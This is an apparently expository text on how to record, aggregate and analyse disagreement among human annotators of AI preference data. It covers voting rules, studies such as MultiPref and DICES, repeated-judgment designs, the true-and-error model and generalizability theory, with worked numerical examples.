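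The main objection is that averaging utilities requires a unit that means the same thing for everyone. Bradley–Terry scores provide one only if equally consistent choices reflect equally strong preferences. Suppose two people prefer answer A to B equally strongly, but one reads carefully and chooses A 95% of the time, while the other is tired and chooses it 73% of the time. Their score gaps are 2.9 and 1.0, so an average of the scores gives the careful reader almost three times the weight. The distortion result has the same weakness because it assumes k is the same for everyone.

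An average also gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. This is desirable when a low-income student needs information about a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a population's most extreme members could be dangerous. If a small group badly wanted a chatbot to insult their opponents, they could outweigh a large majority that mildly preferred civility.

Borda count avoids both problems because it averages percentiles instead of utilities. A developer can calculate it from anonymous comparisons, and it often favours responses that few people strongly dislike. However, the ranking depends on which other responses are in the dataset. That may be reasonable when those responses represent the real alternatives, but it is hard to justify when they are just what a model happened to generate.

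Majority rules don't need a common unit of utility either, and their result between two responses does not depend on how often a third appears. People who reject comparisons of utility between individuals may also see equal votes as the fairest way to settle a disagreement. But a majority with a trivial preference can seriously harm everyone else. If annotators are consistent, the response with the highest average utility may even lose to every other response, as inclusion does in the Pell Grant example. A rule that rejects any response that loses to all the others will therefore sometimes reject the one with the highest average utility.

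Developers can also combine these aims. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group, again assuming that utilities are weighted sums of known features. If a choice gave 80% of people 10 units each and cost the others 30 units each, the average gain would be 2 units. Limiting anyone's expected loss to 15 units would allow that choice at most half the time. Someone has to set that limit. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, but they agree that choosing how to combine people's preferences is a social and policy question as well as a technical one. To apply the limit, the developer must also know how much each person or group stands to lose, which anonymous comparisons do not reveal.

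## Recording disagreement instead of a majority label

Developers who pay several people to judge the same pair of answers often store only the majority's choice. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote then leave the same record, and nobody can later tell which pairs people disagreed about.

Majority voting also makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs of one detailed and one brief answer, and 70% of people would choose the detailed answer each time. With one person's choice per pair, 70% of the labels favour detail and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85. If the developer instead records the majority choice of three people, the detailed answer wins with probability

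0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

and the gap rises to 1.29. With five people per pair it rises to 1.64, and it keeps growing with the size of the panel, although nobody's preference has changed. If the developer keeps every vote as a separate comparison, the gap stays at 0.85.

Models trained on majority labels can also be confidently wrong about contested items. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained a classifier on the majority labels in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 online posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The classifier matched the majority label on 80% of posts with a unanimous vote and 58% of the rest. Its wrong predictions on posts that crowdworkers had split between hate speech and offensive had an average confidence of 71%. Training on the proportions of votes instead lowered that confidence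 to 65% but did not significantly improve accuracy. Keeping the votes preserves a record of disagreement, but a model trained on them may still be unable to predict it.

### What to keep

A useful record has one row for each person's judgment of each pair. It should contain:

- the person's answer, including its strength if the task asks for it
- a code that stays the same for that person throughout the dataset, so that analysts can link the person's answers without knowing their name
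- separate codes for "equally good", "I can't tell" and "I'd rather not answer", which a forced choice would turn into votes
- the person's reason, in a sentence or as highlighted words
- the exact instructions and answer options on the screen.

The instructions determine what an annotator's answer means. An annotator may find one response more accurate and the other more pleasant to read. If half the annotators were asked which response was more accurate and half were asked which was more pleasant to read, the record would show a disagreement between people who might agree on both questions.

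### From noise to human label variation

Dataset builders have often taken disagreement as a sign of poor work and written longer instructions until annotators agreed. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against this practice. In their experiments, people read medical sentences and named the relation between two highlighted terms. One sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another said that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used to control the insects that spread typhus. Annotators disagreed about this sentence because it implies that antibiotics treat typhus without stating it, so their disagreement showed that the sentence was vague.

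The distribution of answers settled after about 15 to 20 people had labeled each sentence, whereas in many projects more than 90% of the examples were seen by only one person. Aroyo and Welty also warned that detailed guidelines can produce agreement without improving quality. One set of guidelines from 2002 told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree even if they read the sentence differently.

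Later work on *natural language inference* tested whether disagreement disappears with more labels. In this task, people read a premise and decide whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowdworkers label nearly 500 items. They found that disagreements often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context people saw. A later project collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items and again found that most of the variation remained.

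This persistence rules out small panels as the cause of most splits. If each person slips 5% of the time on an otherwise clear item, the minority's share will settle near 5%, not 30%. But it does not rule out wavering, because people who waver between answers can produce a stable 70/30 split as easily as fixed camps can.

In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank gave the name *human label variation* to differences between labels that have valid reasons, such as two defensible readings of a sentence. She argued that this variation affects how people collect data, train models and evaluate them, as Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) explain in *What Majority Labels Hide*. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and they argue that the idea of a single "ground truth" still leads people to treat disagreement as technical noise.

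### Contested answers from chatbots

Most of this work concerned questions that were assumed to have a correct answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement in the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. Public datasets of these comparisons had usually included only one annotator's choice per pair or an aggregate of several, so the researchers released the individual annotations for two of the datasets.

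Four people from a pool of 189 judged each MultiPref pair. Each person either marked their preference as slight or significant or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people from a pool of about 1,000 scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as significant. HelpSteer2's original release had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

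Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. They then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
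|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

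In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer ran to 356 words while the other ran to 53. In another, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The request could reasonably be read in two ways, and one response described itself as a robust and scalable server while the other acted as the server by displaying a command prompt.

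The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. This is plausible, but the coding doesn't fully support it. Three of the researchers coded the causes by inferring them from the responses, without asking the annotators why they chose as they did. A large difference in length is easy to see, but an annotator may have chosen for another reason or without much thought. The three coders also agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

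The evidence about reward models is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every individual label, and tested them on 500 new pairs. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
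| Contested | 80% | 66% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66% | 58% |

The models scored the two answers in a contested pair as far apart as those in a pair on which people agreed. Training on every label narrowed the score gap for all pairs but didn't help the models distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. An even split among annotators pulls the gap towards zero for a pair in the training data, but for a new pair the model has to predict the split from the text. The models could partly identify answers that people would consider equally good, but not answers that some people would strongly prefer and others strongly reject. Using a small score gap to detect disagreement worked slightly worse than chance.

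A small study by Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), *Beyond the Binary*, supports the same conclusion. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when several answers could be correct. The estimates are guesses about other people, so they can't replace a record of what those people chose.

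Replacing the annotators with an AI judge does not solve the problem. A language model acting as judge declared a winner about as often in contested MultiPref pairs (74%) as in those with high agreement (73%). When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Who judges which items

Ratings can differ because the people differ or because they saw different items, so researchers also have to decide who judges what. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose their own topics. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models, two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated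 each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. They gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. A code links all of a participant's ratings to a survey about their background and what they want from AI.

This design captures opinions about questions that people care about, and its codes let researchers examine one person's ratings across several conversations. But since no two participants judged the same conversation, a difference in ratings may come from the people, their questions or the answers they received. The model Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings based on only 100 people were quite unstable. Preferences still differed among participants who had asked the same question, such as whether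 God exists, which makes the choice of topic a less likely explanation, though differences between the answers could still explain the result.

For the smaller DICES set, by contrast, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had every rater judge the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation with "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. After 19 raters were removed for poor work, about 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

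DICES raters all judged the same conversations, so their ratings can't differ because they saw different ones. With 350 answers per person, we can also see general differences in strictness. If one rater calls 45% of the conversations unsafe and another calls 25% unsafe, they are almost certainly applying different standards, because momentary slips would rarely move either figure by more than about five percentage points. But an unusual rating of a single conversation could still be a slip. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design. Their screening removed people who gave every conversation the same label, which would also exclude someone who sincerely considered them all safe.

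Bazaid and Zubiaga built the 2026 dataset MuDAS to study differences between communities. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. In early pilots, annotators only had to live in the relevant country, and some gave answers that diverged sharply from the rest. The researchers then required annotators to be citizens who were born in the country and still lived there.

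The same three people judged every comment in their dialect, so disagreements within a trio can't come from a change of annotators. Comparisons between communities are much weaker. Saudi and Egyptian annotators never judged the same comments, so if one trio labelled more comments sexist, its comments might have been more sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that additional annotations could fix this. A trio is also too small to represent a country. Each has two men and one woman, so gender differences within a trio can't be separated from differences between individuals.

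### What reasons can show

A written reason can often show whether someone misread an item or read it correctly and reached an unusual conclusion, which a label alone can't show. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used written reasons to separate errors from valid variation in natural language inference. Four annotators labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all 1,933 explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

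The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation. One item's premise was that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people. An annotator had written that the statement "the Jesuit presence helped to convert local residents" followed from this, because both sentences suggested that "the speaker does not understand". The explanation seems to belong to another item, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it.

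Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations. Removing the rest raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, from 0.35 to 0.50. The average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement remained. These figures may not hold for ordinary data, because the items came from a collection already known for disagreement.

The second round doesn't always separate mistakes from changes of mind. A premise said that a newspaper insert might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and one annotator thought this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5. The annotator later rejected their own explanation, but two others accepted it. By the researchers' definition the label was an error, although the annotator may have changed their mind after reading the other explanations. People can also stand by a mistake. Judging an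 explanation is also different from answering the question again, because someone who prefers answer A may agree that there is a sensible reason for choosing B.

Highlighted words are quicker to collect than explanations. In HateXplain, annotators marked the words that justified their label. Muhumuza and colleagues used these marks to check whether people who disagreed had read the posts differently. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words both annotators highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. If two people mark four words each and have three in common, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

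They looked at posts that annotators had split between hateful and offensive. Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that most of the disagreement comes from annotators missing the relevant words. It is weaker evidence that they have different values, because someone who is unsure whether to call a post with an obvious slur hateful or offensive will probably highlight the slur either way. The researchers say that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

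A person's explanations across many items can show whether they have lasting habits. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of VariErr's four annotators had produced a label and explanation, then tested the classifiers on new items. After the researchers had reduced the influence of the item's content, the best classifier identified the annotator from a single annotation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96% when they averaged 50 annotations by the same person.

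The four people therefore differed in stable ways, but not necessarily in their judgments. One wrote longer explanations than the others, and another used more words like "might" and "could". An annotator could be easy to recognise by such habits and still give inconsistent answers. Because of these habits, removing names from a dataset of written reasons may not make its annotators anonymous.

### Carelessness and vague instructions

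Some of this disagreement would vanish if annotators paid attention and knew what to do. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters, and the annotators in VariErr withdrew 11% of their explanations. Zhang and colleagues traced about a fifth of contested comparisons to prompts with more than one reasonable reading.

Random guessing alone would turn a unanimous preference into a 70/30 split only if 60% of annotators were guessing. Developers can check for guessing by including some pairs with an obvious answer. If 98% of annotators get those right, guessing can't account for a 30% minority on other pairs, unless annotators pay much less attention to difficult ones.

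Aroyo and Welty identified poor workers as those who regularly disagreed with the crowd and also failed to agree with any other individual, after setting aside the least clear sentences. This test protects a minority as long as it has at least two members in the pool. The only person with a particular view would still look like a poor worker, so it is safer to flag such people in the data than to delete them.

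Vague instructions are harder to deal with, because making them more precise changes the question. If a developer tells annotators to prefer the shorter answer whenever both are correct, disagreements about length will mostly disappear, even though some annotators and users still like detail. Precise instructions make sense when the developer has already decided how the system should behave. A developer who wants to learn what people want will learn more by giving two random groups different instructions and comparing their answers. A split that appears under only one wording probably depends on how people understood the task.

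If each person judges each pair only once, even a record of every vote, reason and instruction shows only that people disagreed on that occasion, not whether they would disagree again. Some of them may have been close to choosing the other answer and could have defended it just as well. Finding out requires having the same people judge the same pairs again.

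## Repeating comparisons with the same annotator

Comparison data seldom contain repeats unless someone plans for them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that in votes from Arena, more than 99.9% of combinations of two models and a prompt had only one judgment. In a *test–retest design*, researchers show the same person the same comparison more than once and hide the earlier answer.

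### What a second answer adds

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B twice. Each time, 70 choose A, but 20 of the 100 change their answer between the two comparisons.

| | Second answer A | Second answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer A | 60 | 10 |
| First answer B | 10 | 20 |

Two different people disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). One person's two answers would also differ 42% of the time if everyone chose A with probability 0.7, and would never differ if 70% of people always chose A and the rest always chose B. One person's answers actually differ 20% of the time, which is between these two cases.

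To turn this into an estimate, code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. As before, m is one person's average answer, μ is the average of m over the population, and τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m. Assume that a person's two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, are independent once m is fixed. The average of Y₁Y₂ for that person is then m × m, and averaging over people gives E[m²]. The covariance of the two answers is therefore

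Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[m²] − μ² = Var(m) = τ.

Saravanan and colleagues, who prove this identity, also express it in terms of disagreement rates. The product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − average product)/2. The average product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person answering twice. This gives

D_between = (1 − μ²)/2,

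D_within = (1 − μ² − τ)/2,

D_between − D_within = τ/2.

In the example, 0.42 − 0.20 = 0.22, so τ is 0.44. The total variance of an answer is 1 − μ² = 0.84, which leaves 0.40 for within-person noise. Lasting differences between people therefore account for just over half of the variance. The calculation doesn't need Bradley–Terry scores or any other model of how people choose.

### How many repeats a study needs

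If researchers estimate μ from n single answers and subtract the square of that estimate, μ̂², their estimate of τ will be too low by (1 − μ²)/n on average, or 0.042 with 20 answers. This happens because μ̂² includes each answer multiplied by itself, which is always 1. Averaging only the products of answers from different people removes the bias, and is equivalent to replacing μ̂² with (nμ̂² − 1)/(n − 1).

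Chance variation is usually a bigger problem than this bias. In the example, the product of a person's two answers has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. With 100 people, the standard error of τ is therefore at least 0.08. Estimating τ to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take about 250 people who each answer twice, even if μ were already known. Saravanan and colleagues derive a guarantee that holds for every population, but for the same precision it requires about 3,500 repeats and 14,000 single answers.

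Few projects can afford 250 people per pair, but researchers can average the disagreement rates over many pairs. If four people each judge 250 pairs twice, the study has 1,000 repeats, and a reversal rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because the repeats all come from the same four people. The average also doesn't show which pairs produce the disagreement.

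### Designing the study

A study of responses from a language model could follow these steps:

1. Draw pairs at random from the dataset and store the exact text of both responses.
2. Show each pair twice in one session, with many similar pairs in between.
3. Swap the left and right responses in a random half of the repeats.
4. Invite the same annotators back some days later and repeat the procedure.

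Random selection matters because surprising answers are more likely to be slips. In the table above, 10 of the 30 people who first chose B switched, compared with 10 of the 70 who first chose A. A manager who asked only those who chose B to check their work would find a reversal rate of 33% instead of 20%. Repeating only contested pairs causes a similar problem, since some of them are contested by chance. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated the subjectivity of 250 texts, and they changed their ratings more when their first ratings had been further apart. Researchers who want to concentrate on contested pairs can use the first answers to select them and then estimate τ from the second and third answers.

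The people who return may also differ from those who don't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants came back after three days to judge the same stored responses, while the main analysis included 87 people. If careful annotators are more willing to return, such a study will underestimate noise.

The order of the responses can bias the estimate of τ in either direction. Suppose everyone chooses A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. People don't differ in any lasting way, so τ is zero. If every repeat keeps the original order, people reverse their choice 40% of the time and the estimate is 0.04. If every repeat swaps the order, they reverse 44% of the time and the estimate is −0.04. If a random half of the repeats are swapped, they reverse 42% of the time and the estimate is zero, which is correct. The gap between 40% and 44%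 shows how much position matters.

This effect may be small. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of responses, found no bias towards the first or second one. Still, swapping the order takes almost no extra work. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which studied how similar two responses seemed, swapped the order in all its repeats. It also included pairs of identical responses to check attention. In a preference study, such pairs would reveal annotators who habitually pick one side.

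Repeating comparisons won't reveal a stable misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can easily pass a retest. They suggest also asking equivalent questions in different words, to find preferences that depend on the phrasing. Otherwise, τ includes lasting differences in how people read the task as well as in what they want.

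### The true-and-error model

Psychologists who study choices between gambles also use repeats to separate preferences from mistakes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic introduced an early version of the true-and-error model in 1971, and Michael Birnbaum later developed it. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) applies the model to a choice between A and B that appears twice in a session. The model assumes that each person prefers either A or B throughout the session but gives the wrong answer with probability e, which is below one half. They might misread the question, forget something or press the wrong button.

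If a share p of people truly prefer A, then

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,

P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²,

P(different answers) = 2e(1 − e).

An annotator who chooses A twice either prefers A and made no errors, or prefers B and made two. If the two answers differ, the annotator made exactly one error, whichever item they prefer.

In the example, 2e(1 − e) = 0.20, so e is 0.113. The share of choices for A is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.70, so p is 0.758. Errors pull the recorded split towards 50/50, so a true split of about 76/24 appears as 70/30. Of the 30 people who choose B the first time, between eight and nine actually prefer A.

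The model also gives the same τ. A person's average answer, m, is 1 − 2e for those who prefer A and −(1 − 2e) for those who prefer B, which is about ±0.775. So m² is 0.60 for everyone, and subtracting μ² = 0.16 leaves 0.44. The two methods always agree because (1 − 2e)² equals 1 − 4e(1 − e), which is 1 − 2D_within.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, repeated choices to test whether an apparent minority was real. In an earlier experiment, 13 of 124 undergraduates had given a pair of answers that fitted cumulative prospect theory, a prominent theory of how people weigh risks. Those students might have been following the theory, or they might have made a mistake. When Birnbaum and Bahra had participants make such choices many times, the only people whose answers fitted the theory also fitted the simpler expected utility theory.

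The estimate of τ is more secure than the 76/24 split, which depends on everyone having the same error rate. If 50 of the 100 annotators always chose A, 10 always chose B and 40 tossed a fair coin, they would produce the same table of first and second answers, but only 10% would prefer B, rather than 24%. More repeats can distinguish these populations. If everyone answered four times, 6% would split their answers evenly in the true-and-error population, compared with 15% in the population with coin-tossers.

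There are good reasons to doubt that error rates are equal. Birnbaum reports that a 2007 study with Roman Gutierrez favoured a model in which some people err more than others. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested six simplifying restrictions on choice probabilities, using data on the common ratio effect, in which people tend to switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when both gambles' chances of winning shrink by the same proportion. Two of the restrictions held up, but none of the restrictions on differences between people did, though these had made the model of group data powerful. Researchers who report the 76/24 split should therefore say that it relies on an assumption of this kind.

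Two answers per person are enough to test one prediction of the model, that people switch from A to B as often as from B to A. This prediction can fail because the table has three free proportions and the model has only two unknowns. If 16 people had switched from A to B and only 4 from B to A, the chi-squared statistic would be 7.2, above the 1% threshold of 6.63. The covariance identity also predicts equal switching, so such an imbalance would be evidence against both.

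*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, used an equivalent test with 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" four times. The other changed a label to "annoying" twice and never changed one from it. Neither imbalance was statistically significant, but with so few changes the test could have detected only a large drift.

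### Memory and changes of mind

The covariance identity and the true-and-error model both assume that, given a fixed preference, a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Comparing the two directions of switching can miss failures of this assumption, because memory and changes of mind can affect both directions equally.

When annotators remember their earlier answers, disagreement between people looks more persistent than it is. If they copy their first answer from memory on a quarter of the repeats, the reversal rate in the example falls from 20% to 15%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0.44 to 0.54. The error is larger in a population where everyone wavers and τ is zero. The reversal rate then falls from 42% to 31.5%, which gives an estimate of 0.21.

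Changes of mind have the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of the true-and-error population change their preference between two sessions, half of them in each direction. These people now give different answers 80% of the time instead of 20%, so the overall reversal rate rises to

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.26.

The estimate of τ falls to 0.32, and the estimated error rate rises from 11% to 15%. If annotators also copied remembered answers on 23% of the repeats, the reversal rate would return to 20%, and neither problem would be visible in the table.

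When an annotator changes an answer, the new one is sometimes better. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence before and after the main part of an annotation project. The paper notes that if the two rounds had agreed perfectly, the annotators could not have become more competent.

A long delay reduces memory but allows more real change, so one delay can't solve both problems. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, recommend showing each choice at least twice within a session, mixed in with other choices. They attribute reversals within a short session to error and allow preferences to change between sessions. If 20% of answers differ within a session and 26% differ between sessions, the share of people who changed their minds, c, satisfies

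0.20 + c(1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.26,

which gives 10%. This works only if the other choices prevent people from remembering their answers within the session. Birnbaum describes blocks of about 50 choices, with another 50 or so between blocks. Long responses on distinctive topics may need more separation than gambles that differ only in their numbers.

The delay between sessions also determines which differences between people count as lasting. Two sessions three days apart can show differences that last at least three days, but these may not be the differences that matter for a model people will use for a year.

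### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum's work on repeats led to a dispute with the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues. They had studied whether people's preferences are *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They assumed that a person draws a ranking at random for each choice and that every answer is independent of the others. To make this more plausible, they put other choices in between and stopped participants from reviewing earlier answers. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected that they had not tested whether these precautions worked. He proposed instead that a person's answers share the same underlying preference, while their errors are independent.

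Birnbaum illustrates the difference with a hypothetical participant who faces the same choice twice in each of 20 blocks. The participant chooses A both times in the first 8 blocks and B both times in the other 12. If all the answers were independent, the two answers within a block would differ in about 48% of blocks, but they never do. The participant changes their mind once and makes no errors. A researcher who looked only at the overall proportions, 40% for A and 60% for B, could mistake this single change for constant wavering.

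The same mistake can hide intransitive preferences. Suppose the participant chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in the first 8 blocks, then makes the opposite choices in the other 12. Their answers are intransitive in every block. Yet a mixture of transitive rankings could produce the same overall proportions, so a test based on those proportions would not detect the intransitivity.

Regenwetter and four colleagues replied in 2013. According to Birnbaum, they conceded that their method misdiagnosed such examples, but objected that the true-and-error model also assumes independent answers and becomes untestable if preferences can change between blocks. Birnbaum is right that both theoretical objections are mistaken. In the 70/30 example, errors are independent but answers are not, since 60% of people choose A twice and independent answers would give 49%. The model also remains testable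 when preferences can change between blocks, because it still predicts equal switching in both directions within a block.

Regenwetter's group argued that the violations of independence Birnbaum had reported did not replicate. Birnbaum cites experiments in which some participants reversed all 20 of their choices from one block to another, which would be extremely unlikely if their answers were independent. He and Bahra found such reversals again with different people and procedures. Birnbaum and Wan add that people reverse fewer choices between blocks that are close together in time. Slowly changing preferences could explain this, but fading memory would produce the same pattern. Memory is a poor explanation for the complete reversals, since it should make answers more alike.

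These experiments used gambles, and people may behave differently when they compare chatbot answers. The experiments are still a good reason to test independence in each new study by comparing reversals within and between sessions.

### Adding an option to abstain

Even perfect repeats can't distinguish someone whose preference changes at random from someone who has no preference and guesses. Let α be the share of answers given without a strict preference. In the 70/30 example, where τ is 0.44, the results of Saravanan and colleagues imply only that α is between 0 and 40%. It would be 0 in the true-and-error population and 40% if the coin-tossers have no preference.

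Offering an option like "no preference" measures α directly, provided that people choose it whenever they have no preference and never otherwise. The population with coin-tossers would then record 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for no preference, while the true-and-error population would still split 70/30 between A and B.

Abstentions alone don't reveal τ. If a single round of answers splits 50/10/40, the annotators could be three groups with fixed answers, in which case τ is 0.44, or identical people who give each answer with those probabilities, in which case τ is zero. Saravanan and colleagues added between 2 and 64 repeats, and as many answers with an abstention option, to their simulations of anonymous comparisons. They could reliably distinguish the different kinds of population only by using repeats and abstentions together.

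Repeating a comparison that includes the option to abstain can also show whether the same people abstain each time. If the same 40% abstain both times because they have no preference between the responses, the covariance between a person's first and second abstention (coded as 1 for abstaining and 0 otherwise) is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If everyone sometimes finds the choice difficult and has an independent 40% chance of abstaining each time, the covariance is zero.

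However, the option may change how people answer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey responses shift dramatically when researchers add "I don't know", and an annotator with a slight preference may choose it to save effort. Researchers can check for this by giving a random half of annotators a forced choice. Suppose that, with the option, 50% choose A, 10% choose B and 40% abstain. If the abstainers would otherwise choose at random with equal odds, the forced choice should produce a 70/30 split. If 76% choose A instead, the people who would have abstained must be choosing A about 65% of the time. They may have a slight preference for A, or they may be choosing it for an irrelevant reason, such as its length.

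## Dividing variation among items, annotators and error

Having several people repeat one comparison shows how much their lasting views of that pair differ, but not whether they differ in taste or in habit, such as choosing the first response whenever the decision is close. To tell these apart, researchers need the same people to judge many pairs.

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a standard way to analyse such data. It treats each score as a sum of effects and estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, used it to reanalyse figures on how often phonetic transcriptions agreed. The team doing the work accounted for 0.4% of the variance, so retraining the teams would have achieved little. The level of detail accounted for 34%, with agreement at 89% for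 broad transcriptions and 64% for detailed ones.

### Crossed designs

In a *crossed* design, every annotator judges every pair. In a *nested* design, such as PRISM's, each annotator judges a separate set of pairs.

Suppose annotators rate each pair from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better), and do so on several occasions. The model for annotator j's rating of pair i on occasion t is

X_ijt = μ + p_i + a_j + g_ij + e_ijt.

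Here μ is the overall average, and the other terms are:

- p, the pair effect, which is large if people on average favour A much more in this pair than in others
- a, the annotator effect, which is positive for someone who leans towards A across all pairs
- g, the interaction, which is an annotator's lasting view of one pair beyond what p and a predict
- e, the error, which changes from one occasion to the next.

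The interaction between annotator and item reflects differences in taste. If one annotator likes jokes and another dislikes them, the first will favor A more than the second does when A contains the joke, and B more when B does.

The meaning of the annotator effect depends on how the researchers assigned the letters. A positive effect may be only a habit of choosing the left if A is always the response on the left, but it may be a real preference for a language model if A always comes from that model. Ratings are similarly ambiguous, because a rater who gives high scores may like everything or just use the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore infers personal taste only from the interaction.

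### A worked example

Three annotators rate four pairs twice. Each cell gives the first rating and then the second.

| | Kim | Lee | Mia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Pair 2 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 2, 0 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 |
| Pair 4 | 2, 2 | −3, −3 | −3, −1 | −1 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calculation starts with a *mean square* for each source, which is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of deviations free to vary.

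The error term comes from the differences between each rating and the average of its cell. Six cells contain ratings 2 points apart, and each of these adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the sum of squares, for a total of 12. Each of the 12 cells has one free deviation, so the mean square is 12 / 12 = 1.

The interaction for each cell is the cell's average minus the value predicted from the pair and annotator averages. For Kim on pair 4, the predicted value is −1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the actual average is 2, so the interaction is 2. The squares of all 12 interactions add up to 12. Each cell has two ratings, which doubles this to 24, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 gives 4.

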